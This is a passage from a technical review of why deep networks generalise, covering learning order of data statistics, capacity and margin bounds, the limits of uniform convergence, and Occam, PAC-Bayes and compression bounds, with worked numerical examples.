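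Their theorem is more informative about generalisation. It concerns a linear classifier whose inputs have a very large number of positions. The first position contains the correct label, except in a share *p* of the examples, where it contains the opposite label. One other position, chosen at random for each example, contains a 1, and the rest contain 0. Some solutions fit the training data perfectly but are right on at most half of new examples. But if training starts close enough to the simple rule of predicting the label in the first position, it ends with a classifier that fits all the training labels and is right on a share 1 − *p* of new examples, which is the best possible result.

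The classifier memorises the exceptions through their random positions. A new example almost never has its 1 in a position that a training example used, so the memorised weights rarely cause errors. Some high-order interactions may also be harmless. An interaction that encodes a single mislabelled photograph does not transfer, but it causes no errors if it never appears in new photographs. Kalimeris and colleagues leave open which measure of complexity would imply generalisation in real networks.

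### Simple statistics first

Refinetti, Ingrosso and Goldt (2022), in *Neural networks trained with SGD learn distributions of increasing complexity*, consider the complexity of the data rather than the function. The simplest statistics of a class of images are the average values of its pixels. Next come the covariances, which describe how pairs of pixels vary together, and then higher-order statistics, which involve products of three or more pixel values. They conjecture that networks learn to use these statistics in that order during training.

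To test it, they made three imitations of the CIFAR-10 training set. For the first, they fitted a Gaussian distribution to each class and drew images from it. These images have the right averages and covariances for their class but are otherwise unrealistic. For the second, they trained a separate Wasserstein GAN, a type of image generator, on each class. For the third, they used images generated by a diffusion model, which is more accurate, and labelled by an existing classifier.

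They then trained a ResNet18 four times from the same initial weights, once on the real photographs and once on each imitation. They tested all four on real CIFAR-10 photographs throughout training. The network trained on Gaussian images was as accurate as the one trained on real photographs for about the first 50 steps. This match lasted about 1,000 steps for the network trained on GAN images and about 2,000 for the one trained on diffusion images.

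For the first 50 steps, training on real photographs had no advantage over training on artificial images that preserved only the photographs' averages and covariances. Belrose, Pope and colleagues (2024) made similar images in *Neural Networks Learn Statistics of Increasing Complexity* and remark that they look nothing like aeroplanes, cats or ships. However, networks with the same accuracy may make different mistakes, so equal accuracy over those 50 steps does not prove that the two networks had learned the same thing.

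Refinetti and colleagues also analysed a single artificial neuron that separates two classes with a straight boundary. Its weights first point from the average of one class to the average of the other, then turn to account for the covariances. Finally, fourth-order statistics move the boundary closer to the best position. The boundary stays straight throughout, so a model can use increasingly complicated statistics without its function becoming more complicated. This differs from the account given by Kalimeris and colleagues.

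Belrose and colleagues reversed the experiment by training on real images and testing on altered ones. In one example, they adjusted the pixel values of a photograph of a Pekinese dog to match each pixel's distribution across photographs of goldfish. The result still looks like a dog to a person, but with slightly reddish fur. Between roughly 16 and 4,000 training steps, networks tended to classify these altered images as the class whose statistics the images matched. The effect peaked at around 500 steps and then faded.

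A difference in test images may explain why this result seems to contradict the claim that networks retain the simple classifier. Kalimeris and colleagues tested real images, in which simple statistics and more complex patterns usually indicate the same class. In the altered images, the two conflict, and the fully trained network follows the complex patterns. It may still correctly classify the images that the simple classifier got right, but by using the complex patterns instead.

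To explain why low orders come first, Belrose and colleagues expand the average loss around the average input. For a single input variable with mean *μ*, the expansion is

average of *L*(*x*) = Σ *L*^(*k*)(*μ*)/*k*! × average of (*x* − *μ*)^*k*,

where *L*^(*k*) is the *k*-th derivative of the loss. The division by *k*! makes the high-order terms small at the start unless the derivatives are very large. Training can later increase those derivatives. The researchers offer this as a motivation rather than a proof.

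For text, they prove that the corresponding statistics are the frequencies of short combinations of tokens, which are words or word fragments. They tested the Pythia language models on artificial text that matched real text in its frequencies of single tokens or of neighbouring pairs. The loss on this text fell early in training and then rose, as it had for images. It later fell again because the models learned to infer a text's statistics while processing it.

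Simple statistics plausibly carry over to new data better than high-order ones because far fewer of them distinguish the classes by chance. A CIFAR-10 image consists of 3,072 numbers, so each class has 3,072 averages, about 4.7 million variances and covariances, and about 4.8 billion third-order statistics, but only 5,000 training images. These experiments show when a network uses each kind of statistic, but they do not measure how much each kind contributes to the generalisation gap. *DNNs, Dataset Statistics, and Correlation Functions* (2025) adopts the conjecture to support its own account of learning.

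### Through depth and training time

A network can learn distinctions during training in an order similar to the one in which they appear across its layers. In *An unsupervised tour through the hidden pathways of deep neural networks*, a thesis completed in 2022, Doimo (2025) examined how a 152-layer ResNet groups ImageNet photographs. Animals and objects form separate groups at layer 97, and the individual classes appear only around layer 140. During training, the network also learns to separate animals from objects before it separates the individual classes. Both groupings appear late in the network, whereas Fel and colleagues could read simple features out of much earlier layers. Both results can hold because a layer can contain readable information about the sky without grouping its images by it.

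Ruan, Gai and Zhang (2025), in *Feature Dynamics as Implicit Data Augmentation*, combined the early layers of a network from one point in training with its later layers from another. For a ResNet-20 on CIFAR-10, they attached the later layers from epoch 300 to the early layers from epoch 150 or any later epoch. The combined networks still classified over 98% of the training images correctly, and on test images they usually made the same predictions as the complete network from epoch 300. Ruan and colleagues suggest that the slowly changing early features act like data augmentation, because the later layers receive many variants of each image and become robust to them.

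When Ruan and colleagues randomised 40% of the training labels, the combined networks agreed with the complete one much less often. This fits their explanation, but wrong labels also force a network to memorise, which may change its early layers more from epoch to epoch. Agreement could then fall even if the changing features had never helped generalisation. They outline a bound that would link the changing features to the generalisation gap, but nobody can yet compute it.

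## Margins, norms and capacity

The explanations so far depend on which features a network uses. An older approach starts instead from the capacity of a class of models. One can measure capacity by counting the ways the class can label a set of inputs or, more informatively, from the size of a model's weights and the confidence of its answers.

### VC dimension

The VC dimension, named after Vladimir Vapnik and Alexey Chervonenkis, is the largest number of inputs that a class of models can label in every possible way. Straight lines can split three points on a sheet of paper into two groups in all eight ways, unless the points lie on one line. No four points allow all 16 ways. For example, if the points are the corners of a square, no line separates one diagonal pair from the other. The VC dimension of straight lines is therefore 3.

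For a class with VC dimension *V* and *n* training examples, the generalisation gap is guaranteed to be at most roughly √(*V*/*n*). For networks with *P* weights in *L* layers, *V* grows roughly in proportion to *PL* log *P*. Li and Xu calculated this product for a fully connected network with 115 million weights, trained on the 60,000 images of MNIST, and got 21 billion. Using this as *V* gives a bound of about 600, although a gap can never exceed 1 and the network's actual gap was 0.021.

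### Confident answers from small weights

Rademacher complexity can give much smaller values because it takes the size of the weights into account. For models that return a score *f*(*x*), the definition given earlier becomes

*R* = (1/*n*) × average over random signs of the maximum over *f* of Σ *ε_i* *f*(*x_i*),

where each sign *ε_i* is +1 or −1 with equal probability. Take linear models, whose score is the weighted sum *w*·*x*, and suppose that the weight vector *w* has a length of at most *B* and every input a length of at most 1. For given signs, the best *w* points in the direction of Σ *ε_i* *x_i*, so the maximum is *B* times the length of that sum. Because the signs are random, the inputs largely cancel, and the sum has an average length of at most √*n*. Hence *R* is at most *B*/√*n*, however many weights the model has.

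Small weights alone prove nothing, because one can shrink them without changing any answer, as with the support vector machine above. The margin closes this loophole. Choose a threshold *γ* and give each training example a loss of 1 if the model gets it wrong, 0 if the model gets it right with a margin of at least *γ*, and a value in between for smaller margins. Changing a score by some amount changes this loss by at most that amount divided by *γ*, so the complexity of the losses is at most *R*/*γ*. Bartlett, Foster and Telgarsky (2017), in *Spectrally-normalized margin bounds for neural networks*, state the general guarantee that follows. For the linear models above, it says that with probability at least 1 − *δ*,

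true risk ≤ share of training examples with a margin below *γ* + 2*B*/(*γ*√*n*) + 3√(ln(1/*δ*)/(2*n*)).

If a model whose weight vector has Euclidean norm 10 classifies all 50,000 training examples correctly with a margin of at least 1, the second term is 9 percentage points and the third is below 2 points for *δ* = 5%. Both figures are the same whether the model has 20 weights or 20 million.

Such a fit is informative because it is possible only if the labels depend on the inputs in some regular way. Fitting 50,000 random labels with a margin of 1 each would require a weight vector with an average length of at least √50,000, or about 224, compared with 10 here.

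Doubling every weight doubles both the norm and the margin, so only their ratio matters. *Explaining generalization in deep learning* (2021) points out that a bound containing the margin without the norms cannot be valid, because scaling up the weights would make it arbitrarily small.

### High degree, small total strength

Polynomial degree affects the two measures of capacity very differently. For example, a classifier with 20 inputs, each +1 or −1, might return the sign of a weighted sum of products of those inputs. Counting the constant, there are 211 products of degree 2 or less and 1,048,576 products in total.

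The VC dimension equals the number of products. With 211 coefficients, there are 211 inputs on which the coefficients can be chosen to produce any scores, and therefore any labels. For any 212 inputs, some weighted sum of the scores, with fixed weights that are not all zero, equals zero for every choice of coefficients. A labelling that gave each score the same sign as its weight would make this sum positive, so that labelling is impossible.

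Now limit the sum of the absolute values of the coefficients, here called the total strength, to *B*. To match random signs as well as possible, a polynomial should spend all of *B* on the one product that agrees with them best. The best agreement grows only slowly with the number of products *N*. Massart's lemma, a standard result that Bartlett and colleagues also use, gives

*R* ≤ *B* √(2 ln(2*N*)/*n*).

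The table compares the two guarantees for 10,000 training examples, with *B* and *γ* both equal to 1. It leaves out the term for *δ* and sets the constant in the VC bound to 1.

| Highest degree | Products (= VC dimension) | VC bound on the gap (points) | Bound from total strength (points) |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 21 | 4.6 | 5.5 |
| 2 | 211 | 14.5 | 7.0 |
| 3 | 1,351 | 36.8 | 8.0 |
| 4 | 6,196 | 78.7 | 8.7 |
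| 20 | 1,048,576 | 1,024 | 10.8 |

Raising the degree from 2 to 20 multiplies the VC dimension, which depends on the number of available terms, by about 5,000. When the total strength of the terms is limited instead, the bound grows by a factor of only 1.55.

The product of all 20 inputs, for example, has a total strength of 1 and a margin of 1 on every input. If it fits 10,000 randomly chosen examples, its true risk is at most about 15% with 95% probability, even though it has the highest possible order. This guarantee does not make the product any easier for a network to find. In the theory of Abbe and colleagues, the product has leap 20, which is too high for ordinary training to find it.

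Most functions have a large total strength. If we label all 1,048,576 possible inputs at random, the coefficients are typically about 0.001 in size, and their sizes add up to roughly 800, which makes the bound useless. Requiring a low total strength therefore rules out most functions, but this restriction does not depend on order.

The result also depends on limiting the sum of the coefficients' absolute values. If one limits the sum of their squares to 1 instead, *R* is at most √(*N*/*n*), and high degrees need as many examples as in the VC bound. Kernel regression controls a weighted sum of squares, with larger weights for components with smaller eigenvalues. This helps explain why it needs so many examples to learn high-degree terms.

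The bound from total strength also holds for AND interactions, because each is either present or absent. Quanshi Zhang and colleagues minimise this total, the sum of absolute values, to find a sparse description. However, they calculate new interactions for each input, whereas the bound requires one set of coefficients for all inputs, so it does not apply directly to their measurements.

### The spectrally normalised bound

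In a deep network, each layer can amplify the output of the one before, so the length of the whole weight vector is a poor measure of how large the scores can become. Bartlett and colleagues replace it with a quantity they call spectral complexity. Up to constants and some logarithmic factors, they prove that

true risk ≤ share of training examples with a margin of at most *γ* + ‖*X*‖ *Q* ln(*W*)/(*γn*) + √(ln(1/*δ*)/*n*).

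‖*X*‖ is the square root of the sum of the squared lengths of all training inputs. If every input has length 1, then ‖*X*‖/*n* is 1/√*n*, as in the linear case. *W* is the width of the widest layer, or the number of inputs if that is larger, and it appears only in a logarithm. The spectral complexity *Q* is a product of two factors:

*Q* = Π *ρ_i* *s_i* × (Σ (*b_i*/*s_i*)^(2/3))^(3/2).

In the first factor, *s_i* is the spectral norm of layer *i*'s weight matrix, which is the most the matrix can stretch any vector. Similarly, *ρ_i* is the most the layer's nonlinear step can stretch the difference between two inputs. It equals 1 if the step sets negative values to zero. The product of all the *s_i* and *ρ_i* limits how far the scores can move when the input moves by one unit.

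The second factor corrects for the number of directions in which the layers act. The difference between a unit's incoming weights and a reference chosen before training is a vector, and *b_i* is the sum of the lengths of these vectors over all units in layer *i*. The reference can be zero. For a ResNet, whose layers pass on their input with a modification, Bartlett and colleagues suggest using the identity matrix as the reference, so that *b_i* measures only the modification.

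The bound does not count weights, but it can still depend on width through *b_i*. For example, if a network has five layers of 1,000 units that rotate their input without stretching it, and the reference is zero, the first factor is 1, but every *b_i* is 1,000 and *Q* is about 11,000. With 50,000 inputs of length 1 and a margin of 1, the main term is already about 50 before the logarithm is included.

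The first factor is also a worst case, because the direction that one layer stretches most may not be the direction that the next layer stretches most. Bartlett and colleagues prove that limiting only the product of the spectral norms cannot avoid this worst case, because the Rademacher complexity of all networks within the limit grows in proportion to the limit.

Li and Xu calculated the bound for fully connected networks on MNIST and obtained values between 2 × 10^15 and 1.5 × 10^16, while the actual generalisation gaps were about 0.02. Even if these values still need to be divided by √*n*, which is about 245, the results would be in the trillions.

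Spectral complexity is useful for comparing networks. Bartlett and colleagues trained AlexNet on CIFAR-10 with true and with random labels. The raw margins at the end of training were similar, but after division by spectral complexity and the size of the data, they were clearly smaller for random labels. The normalised margins therefore distinguish the two cases, which VC dimension does not. During training, the product of spectral norms rose along with the generalisation gap but kept growing after the gap had levelled off. Dividing the product by the margin removed this growth.

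The normalised margins were also larger for MNIST than for CIFAR-10, as expected, since MNIST is easier. They were about as small for CIFAR-100, which has 100 classes of similar photographs, as for CIFAR-10 with random labels. This is less reassuring, because the CIFAR-100 labels do contain something to learn. Weight decay hardly changed the margins. The researchers leave open why gradient descent should find large ones.

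### Predicting the gap from margins

In *Predicting the Generalization Gap in Deep Networks with Margin Distributions* (2018), Jiang, Krishnan and colleagues looked for the best prediction of the generalisation gap rather than a guarantee. They estimated how far each correctly classified training example lies from the boundary between its own class and the highest-scoring other class, both at the input and at three hidden layers. The estimate is the difference between the two classes' scores divided by how fast that difference changes as the input or activations change. They then divided each distance by the spread of the activations at that layer, so that rescaling the activations has no effect.

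They then summarised the distances at each layer by five numbers, including the median and quartiles, and fitted a linear formula that predicts the gap from the logarithms of all 20 numbers. The table shows the results for three collections of networks. For the last column, they fitted the formula to 90% of the networks and predicted the gaps of the other 10%.

| Networks | Number | Gaps (points) | Adjusted *R*² | *R*² on other networks |
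|---|---|---|---|---|
| Nine-layer networks, CIFAR-10 | 216 | 1 to 35 | 0.94 | 0.90 |
| ResNet-32, CIFAR-10 | 216 | 6 to 13.5 | 0.87 | 0.81 |
| ResNet-32, CIFAR-100 | 324 | 1 to 75 | 0.97 | 0.96 |

On the nine-layer networks, the margins of Bartlett and colleagues reached an adjusted *R*² of 0.73. These margins use only the output layer, which gives five numbers rather than 20. Having fewer numbers does not explain the result, because four well-chosen numbers from two hidden layers still reached 0.89.

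These predictions are impressive, but they support the margin explanation less than they seem to. Jiang and colleagues fitted the formula separately to each collection, and the fit determines whether a larger margin at a given layer predicts a smaller or a larger gap. In one comparison, a network with 85% test accuracy had larger margins at the hidden layers than one with 55%, but slightly smaller margins at the input. They also trained every configuration two or three times, so most of the networks in the last column shared a configuration with a network used for fitting.

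They obtained small gaps in some networks by using weight decay strong enough to lower training accuracy. These networks resemble model A, described at the beginning, which had a small gap but was not the better model.

Zhang and Louis could reverse the trend of several measures with a small change to training. One was the path norm, which combines the products of the weights along all routes from input to output. They calculated it for ResNet-50 networks trained on FashionMNIST, a collection of small pictures of clothing. With SGD and momentum, the path norm was about 100,000 for the smallest training sets and fell steadily as the sets grew. With Adam, another common optimiser, at the same learning rate, it was near 0.1 and had no consistent trend. Reducing Adam's learning rate from 0.01 to 0.001 brought it back above 100,000. The test error barely changed, and dividing the path norm by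 the margin did not remove the problem.

The norm can keep changing after training accuracy reaches 100%. In the run with Adam at the higher learning rate, the path norm rose from about 0.01 to 1 during training and was still rising after that point. Zhang and Louis suggest that the optimiser continues to scale up the scores. They also prove that, for networks whose output does not depend on the scale of their weights, two training schedules can produce identical predictions at every step but very different weight sizes.

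### The limits of uniform convergence

A more fundamental objection is that spectral bounds can grow with the training set while the test error falls. Nagarajan and Kolter showed this in *Uniform convergence may be unable to explain generalization in deep learning* (2019). They trained five-layer networks on MNIST with one example per step, and stopped when 99% of the training examples had a margin of at least 10. As the number of training examples *n* grew, the test error fell roughly as 1/*n*^0.43, but the bounds rose at least as fast as *n*^0.68. At these rates, 16 times as many examples would cut the test error by more than two thirds and raise the bounds more than sixfold. The bounds rose because the product of spectral norms grew in proportion to *n*. The problem was less severe with larger batches.

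Nagarajan and Kolter suspected a problem with uniform convergence, the method behind these bounds. It guarantees that every model in a class has a training error close to its true risk, except on a small share *δ* of possible training sets. A smaller class gives a tighter guarantee, and the smallest useful class contains only the models that the training algorithm produces. Nagarajan and Kolter constructed examples in which the guarantee is worthless even for that class.

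In the simplest example, each input consists of a few signal coordinates, which determine the label *y* = ±1, and a very large number *D* of noise coordinates. The noise is Gaussian, with a squared length of about 32. A linear classifier starts with all weights at zero and takes one gradient step for each training example. Its signal weights then contribute 4*y* to the score of any input. Its noise weights are the sum of the training examples' noise vectors, each multiplied by its label.

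The noise weights contribute almost nothing to the margin on a new example, because the new noise is unrelated to the old. If *D* is 1,000 times the number of training examples, this contribution has a standard deviation of about 1, and the classifier is wrong on fewer than one new example in 20,000. On a training example, the noise weights contain the example's own noise, which raises the margin by about 32, to about 36.

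Reversing the sign of the noise in every training example, while keeping the labels, changes the own-noise contribution from +32 to −32. The margin becomes about −28, so the classifier gets every example wrong. Yet the reversed training set is as probable as the original, because Gaussian noise is symmetric. A guarantee that excludes only a small share of training sets must therefore cover many pairs of original and reversed sets. It has to allow for a classifier with a true risk near 0 and an error of 100% on a permitted training set, which makes the bound close to 1.

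Nagarajan and Kolter found the same effect in a two-layer network with 100,000 hidden units, trained to tell whether a point in 1,000 dimensions lay on a sphere of radius 1 or one of radius 1.1. They moved each training point to the other sphere and changed its label to match. The network misclassified all the moved points, even though its error on ordinary test points was small and fell with more data. They conjecture that deep networks generally learn a boundary that is simple on a large scale but has many tiny irregularities around the training examples.

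One reply is that this failure is harmless, because the error on the reversed training set is much higher than the true risk, whereas overfitting makes training error lower than the true risk. The example might not undermine a guarantee that rules out only overfitting. Nagarajan and Kolter accept this, but they know of no easy way to make the existing techniques one-sided. They show that even PAC-Bayes bounds, which researchers usually state in one-sided form, are nearly useless here. They also say that their results do not rule out useful bounds for networks trained with weight decay, which is common in practice.

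Another reply is to simplify the classifier before bounding its error. Without its noise weights, the linear classifier has only a few parameters, and an ordinary bound works well. Nagarajan and Kolter object that this explains only the simplified classifier, and that in their example no uniform convergence bound can extend the result to the original. But the simplified classifier does show that the correct answers come from the signal weights. The noise weights are too weak on new examples to change those answers. Kalimeris and colleagues' theorem describes a similar division, in which the memorised exceptions rarely affect new examples.

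### Bounds from the spectrum of learned features

Li and Xu's bound, mentioned at the beginning, depends on the activations of the trained network. Informally,

gap ≲ √(Σ (*d_l* + *d*_(*l*−1)) *e_l* / *n*),

where layer *l* has *d*_(*l*−1) inputs and *d_l* outputs. The effective dimension *e_l* counts the directions in which the activations entering the layer are large enough to matter at a chosen resolution, with a logarithmic weight for their size. Li and Xu call the sum, in its exact form, the Riemannian Dimension. In their widest network on MNIST, the activations entering one layer had 4,096 coordinates but only 12 directions above the resolution. That layer has 16.8 million weights, but it adds only about 98,000 to the sum, before the logarithmic weights.

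The theorem covers fully connected networks and a loss between 0 and 1 that does not change too abruptly with the output. Its unconditional form depends on the activations on all possible inputs, which nobody can observe. To use training data alone, one must assume that the important directions in the training activations also capture nearly all the variation on new inputs, at every layer and for every permitted setting of the weights. The experiments rely on this assumption without testing it.

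Nagarajan and Kolter say that their objection also applies to bounds that give each model its own value. It seems to apply to Li and Xu's theorem too, although that theorem limits only how far the test loss exceeds the training loss. Applying the theorem to one minus the loss gives the same limit on how far the training loss exceeds the test loss. In the linear example, reversing the noise changes neither the size of the weights nor the spectrum of the inputs, so the bound has the same value for the original and reversed training sets. The bound must be close to 1 for the reversed set, so it is also close to 1 for the original.

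In Li and Xu's experiments, the Riemannian Dimension was far smaller than the VC dimension but still too large for a useful guarantee. It fell from 64 million to 48 million as the fully connected networks on MNIST grew from 6 million to 115 million weights. Dividing 48 million by the 60,000 training examples and taking the square root gives a bound of about 28. The generalisation gap stayed between 1.6 and 2.2 points without a clear trend, so the fall in the Riemannian Dimension did not predict much.

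The measure did better on ResNets trained on CIFAR-10. As depth increased from 20 to 110 layers, complexity fell from 8.8 million to 2.6 million and the generalisation gap fell from 7.5 to 5.8 points, though the 32-layer network had higher complexity and a smaller gap than the 20-layer one. The bound for the deepest network is still about 7.

Li and Xu treated the ResNets as fully connected networks in these calculations and used products of spectral norms to estimate how strongly later layers amplify a change. For the 110-layer network, this method gave an effective rank of zero for most layers, including the input. A network that used no direction of its input could not classify photographs, so the zeros must come from the approximations or from a very coarse resolution.

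## Simplicity of the whole function

The number of bits needed to write down the function a network computes also gives a bound on the generalisation gap. If the description is short enough, the gap must be small, even if the function combines every part of its input. The theoretical ideal is Kolmogorov complexity, the length of the shortest computer program that computes the function. No general method can calculate this length, but the length of any program that computes the function is an upper limit.

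### The Occam bound

Wilson bases his argument on an old theorem, often called the Occam bound after the principle of preferring the simplest explanation. Its proof begins with a single function chosen before anyone sees the data. Hoeffding's inequality, a standard result about averages, implies that the function's true risk exceeds its error on *m* random training examples by more than *t* with probability at most exp(−2*mt*²).

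Training chooses a function after seeing the data, so the guarantee must hold for all candidates at once. The proof therefore divides the permitted probability of failure, *δ*, among them. Each function *h* gets a share *P*(*h*), fixed in advance, and the shares add up to at most 1. Setting exp(−2*mt*²) equal to *P*(*h*)*δ* and solving for *t* gives

gap ≤ √((ln(1/*P*(*h*)) + ln(1/*δ*)) / (2*m*)).

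The probability that this fails for any function at all is at most the sum of the *P*(*h*)*δ*, which is at most *δ*.

Now give every function with a description of *K* bits the share 2^(−*K*). These shares add up to at most 1 if no description is the beginning of another. To see why, imagine flipping a coin until the results spell out a complete description. Each description of *K* bits comes up with probability 2^(−*K*), and the probabilities of different outcomes cannot exceed 1 in total. With probability at least 1 − *δ*, therefore,

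gap ≤ √((*K* ln 2 + ln(1/*δ*)) / (2*m*)).

With 50,000 examples and *δ* = 5%, a description of 1,000 bits limits the gap to 8.3 points, and one of 8,000 bits (one kilobyte) limits it to 23.6 points. At about 18 kilobytes, the bound reaches 100 points and becomes useless. The weights of the small Inception network take up 53 million bits at 32 bits each, which gives a bound of about 1,900 points. They would have to be compressed by a factor of more than 360 to bring the bound below 100 points.

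Unlike VC dimension, the bound can distinguish true labels from random ones. Specifying one of ten classes for each of 50,000 images takes about 166,000 bits, and almost no random labelling has a much shorter description. A network that fits random labels must therefore compute a function with a long description, for which the bound exceeds 100 percentage points. The function may be much simpler if the network fits the true labels.

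The length of a description depends on the language. Wilson points out that a compiler can translate between any two programming languages, so the choice of language adds at most the length of the compiler to the description. He puts this at no more than a few kilobytes, which he considers negligible compared with datasets of terabytes. For CIFAR-10, however, a single kilobyte can weaken the bound by more than 20 points. The bound holds for any language fixed before seeing the data, so that language can include the network's architecture and the code that runs it without lengthening the description.

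### PAC-Bayes bounds

The Occam bound charges for identifying one exact function, although many similar functions may do equally well. PAC-Bayes bounds, mentioned earlier, avoid this cost by covering the average error of functions drawn from a distribution *Q*, which may depend on the training data. In place of ln(1/*P*(*h*)) they use the Kullback-Leibler divergence

KL(*Q*‖*P*) = average over *Q* of ln(*Q*(*h*)/*P*(*h*)),

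plus a small correction. If *Q* chooses evenly among 1,024 functions with descriptions of 1,000 bits each, the cost falls by log₂ 1,024 = 10 bits, to 990.

The saving is much larger for a network whose weights can vary without affecting its answers, because one then only needs to specify them roughly. Li and Xu use the same principle in their bound, replacing the prior probability of a single function with the combined prior probability of all functions within a chosen distance of it. This makes the bound usable when there is a continuum of functions, each with a probability of zero. Wilson considers that problem artificial, because a computer stores weights with finite precision, so it can represent only finitely many functions.

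### Description length and order

Description length and interaction order can rank functions very differently. Suppose the candidates are the AND and the parity of every non-empty set of 20 inputs. To describe one of them, we need 1 bit to choose between AND and parity, 4.3 bits for the order and enough bits to pick out the set among all sets of that order. The table gives the Occam bound for 1,000 examples and *δ* = 5%. (The fractions of bits cause no problem, because the bound only requires probabilities.)

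| Order | Possible sets | Bits to name the set | Bits in total | Bound on the gap (points) |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 20 | 4.3 | 9.6 | 7.0 |
| 2 | 190 | 7.6 | 12.9 | 7.7 |
| 5 | 15,504 | 13.9 | 19.2 | 9.0 |
| 10 | 184,756 | 17.5 | 22.8 | 9.7 |
| 18 | 190 | 7.6 | 12.9 | 7.7 |
| 20 | 1 | 0 | 5.3 | 5.8 |

The functions of all 20 inputs have the highest order but the shortest descriptions, because there is only one set of 20 inputs to choose. A function of low order can also have a long description. A weighted sum of all 190 pairs of inputs, with an arbitrary 8-bit weight for each pair, has order 2 but takes 1,520 bits to describe. Its bound is 73 points.

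When a function consists of many unrelated interactions, keeping their order low shortens its description. Listing 100 arbitrary sets of the 20 inputs, each with an 8-bit strength, takes 2,800 bits, but only about 1,570 if no set has more than two members. Halving the number of interactions instead would save slightly more. Neither saving matters if the interactions all follow from one short rule, as the 1,023 AND interactions of the sky detector do.

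The guarantee for parity applies only if training finds the parity function, and, as we saw, it rarely does. So short descriptions can explain generalisation only if networks tend to compute functions that have them.

### Functions of random networks

In *Deep learning generalizes because the parameter-function map is biased towards simple functions*, Valle Pérez, Camargo and Louis (2018) tested this tendency in untrained networks with seven binary inputs, two hidden layers of 40 units and one binary output. The inputs have 128 possible combinations, so a string of 128 zeros and ones describes each function, and there are 2^128, or about 3 × 10^38, such strings. The researchers sampled up to 10 billion random settings of the weights and counted how often each function appeared.

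Some functions appeared very often in the sample. If all functions were equally likely, it would almost certainly have contained no repeats. The *r*-th most common function had a probability close to 1/(88.7*r*), or about 1% for the most common one. If this formula holds for all functions, their probabilities span 39 orders of magnitude. That range is an extrapolation, since a sample of 10 billion can directly show only about ten orders of magnitude.

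All the common functions were simple according to Lempel-Ziv complexity, which measures how far repeated patterns allow one to compress a string. This agrees with a result from information theory that limits a function's probability to

*P*(*f*) ≤ 2^(−*aK*(*f*) + *b*),

where *K*(*f*) is an estimate of the function's complexity, and *a* and *b* are constants that depend on the network but not on the function. The result does not prove that networks have a bias, only that any bias must take this form. It also leaves room for simple functions that are rare. Parity seems to be one of them, judging by Kövér and colleagues' theorem about random transformers.

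The experiment also does not show whether a function is probable because it has a short description or because it has low degree. Valle Pérez and colleagues found that a function's probability was also related to the size of its smallest logical formula and to two measures of how sensitive its output is to changes in the input. Functions with low average sensitivity consist mostly of low-degree terms.

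### Weakening the preference

A network may prefer simple functions but generalise well for some other reason. Mingard, Rees and colleagues (2025) tested this possibility in *Deep neural networks have an inbuilt Occam's razor* by varying the strength of the preference. They used the same seven-input setting, but with ten-layer networks whose nonlinear step is the tanh function. In such networks, larger random starting weights weaken the preference, so the researchers compared starting weights with standard deviations of 1 and 8.

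They trained each network on 64 of the 128 inputs until it made no mistakes, then tested it on the other 64. About 2 × 10^19 functions fit any such training set, and one picked at random does no better than chance on the remaining inputs. When the target function was simple, the networks with the weaker preference made many more errors than those with the stronger one. They usually found functions more complex than the target, whereas the others usually found simpler ones. Both kinds of network did badly on very complex targets.

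With the larger starting weights, the preference for simple functions was weaker, but the simplest functions were still an estimated 10^25 times more probable than the average function. This did not offset the larger number of complex functions, because the number of functions with complexity *K* grows like 2^*K*. If each function's probability is proportional to 2^(−*K*), every level of complexity has about the same total probability. The networks with the smaller starting weights came close to this balance. If the probability were instead proportional to 2^(−0.9*K*), the total at each level would grow like 2^(0.1*K*), and functions of complexity 120 would together be 1,024 times as likely as those of complexity 20.

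Mingard and colleagues also predicted how complex the functions found by training would be. A function that is wrong on a share *ε* of all inputs fits *m* random training examples with a probability of about (1 − *ε*)^*m*. For an error rate of 10% and 64 examples, this is about 0.1%. For each level of complexity, they averaged this probability over the five most accurate functions at that level, then multiplied it by the probability that a random network computes a function of that complexity. The result closely matched the complexities of the functions that trained networks computed. The calculation uses the target function, so it explains the outcome of training but could not replace a test set.

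Changing the size of the starting weights may affect training in other ways, such as making it harder. To check this, the researchers used Gaussian processes to calculate the outcome of a similar experiment exactly, without gradient descent. The outcome closely matched that of the trained networks, so difficulties with gradient descent are unlikely to be the main reason for the trained networks' results.

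The evidence from images is less complete. Fully connected networks trained on 1,000 MNIST or 5,000 CIFAR-10 images also generalised worse when they started with larger weights, and random networks with larger weights computed more complex functions. But Mingard and colleagues could not repeat the full prediction because there were too many possible functions. They also claim only to explain why large networks generalise at all, not why one good network does better than another, which may depend on how training changes the features.

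### Soft preferences

In another experiment, Mingard and colleagues discarded every function above a chosen complexity. As they raised this limit beyond the complexity of the target function, a learner that picked at random among the functions that fit the training data made steadily more errors. Networks with the strong bias towards simplicity hardly got worse, because they rarely learned the complex functions that a lower limit would have excluded.

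Wilson makes this a general principle. A model should be able to represent any function, but should be biased towards simple ones among those that fit the data. He calls this a soft inductive bias, as opposed to a hard restriction on what the model can represent. The polynomial of order 150 described earlier has such a bias because its penalty is Σ 2^*j* *w_j*², where *w_j* is the coefficient of *x*^*j*. A coefficient of a given size therefore adds 1,024 times as much to the penalty at order 11 as at order 1.

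He compared three polynomials on data from three different functions, with 10 to 100 training examples and 100 repetitions. One polynomial had order 2 and one had order 15, both without a penalty. The third had order 15 and a penalty that increased with order. This third polynomial did as well as or better than the others on every function and at every sample size. Limiting the order to 2 hurt performance when the true function was more complicated, and order 15 without a penalty overfitted small samples.

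In these examples, Wilson favours functions of low order, where order means the exponent of *x* rather than the number of inputs. His argument is therefore compatible with the view based on interaction order. The Occam bound holds for any prior, including one that favours interactions between few inputs, and a prior is useful if it gives enough weight to the function that training finds. The disagreement is about which preference real networks have.

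Wilson attributes much of this preference to the architecture rather than the training algorithm. He cites an experiment by Chiang and colleagues (2022), who drew weights at random until a network had a low training loss. These networks generalised about as well as trained ones. Wilson concludes that most of the weight settings that fit the data also generalise well, so the training algorithm does not have to favour them. However, guessing weights is feasible only for small problems, and he accepts that the training algorithm can improve generalisation further.

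### Compression bounds

One can apply the Occam bound to a real network by storing the trained network in as small a file as possible and using the file size, with a small correction, as *K*. Wilson reports that Lotfi and colleagues (2022) used this method to show that, with 95% probability, the true risk of their CIFAR-10 network, which has millions of weights, is at most 16.6%. For comparison, the small Inception network had a test error of about 14%, and the norm-based bounds for MNIST were in the trillions.

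Generalisation bounds are harder to obtain for language models. Their usual loss, the negative logarithm of the probability they give to the next token, has no upper limit. The Occam bound requires one, so researchers have to adapt the loss. The tokens in a document also depend on one another, so they are not independent examples. Lotfi, Finzi and colleagues (2023), in *Non-Vacuous Generalization Bounds for Large Language Models*, treated whole documents as the examples and obtained the first informative bounds for such models.

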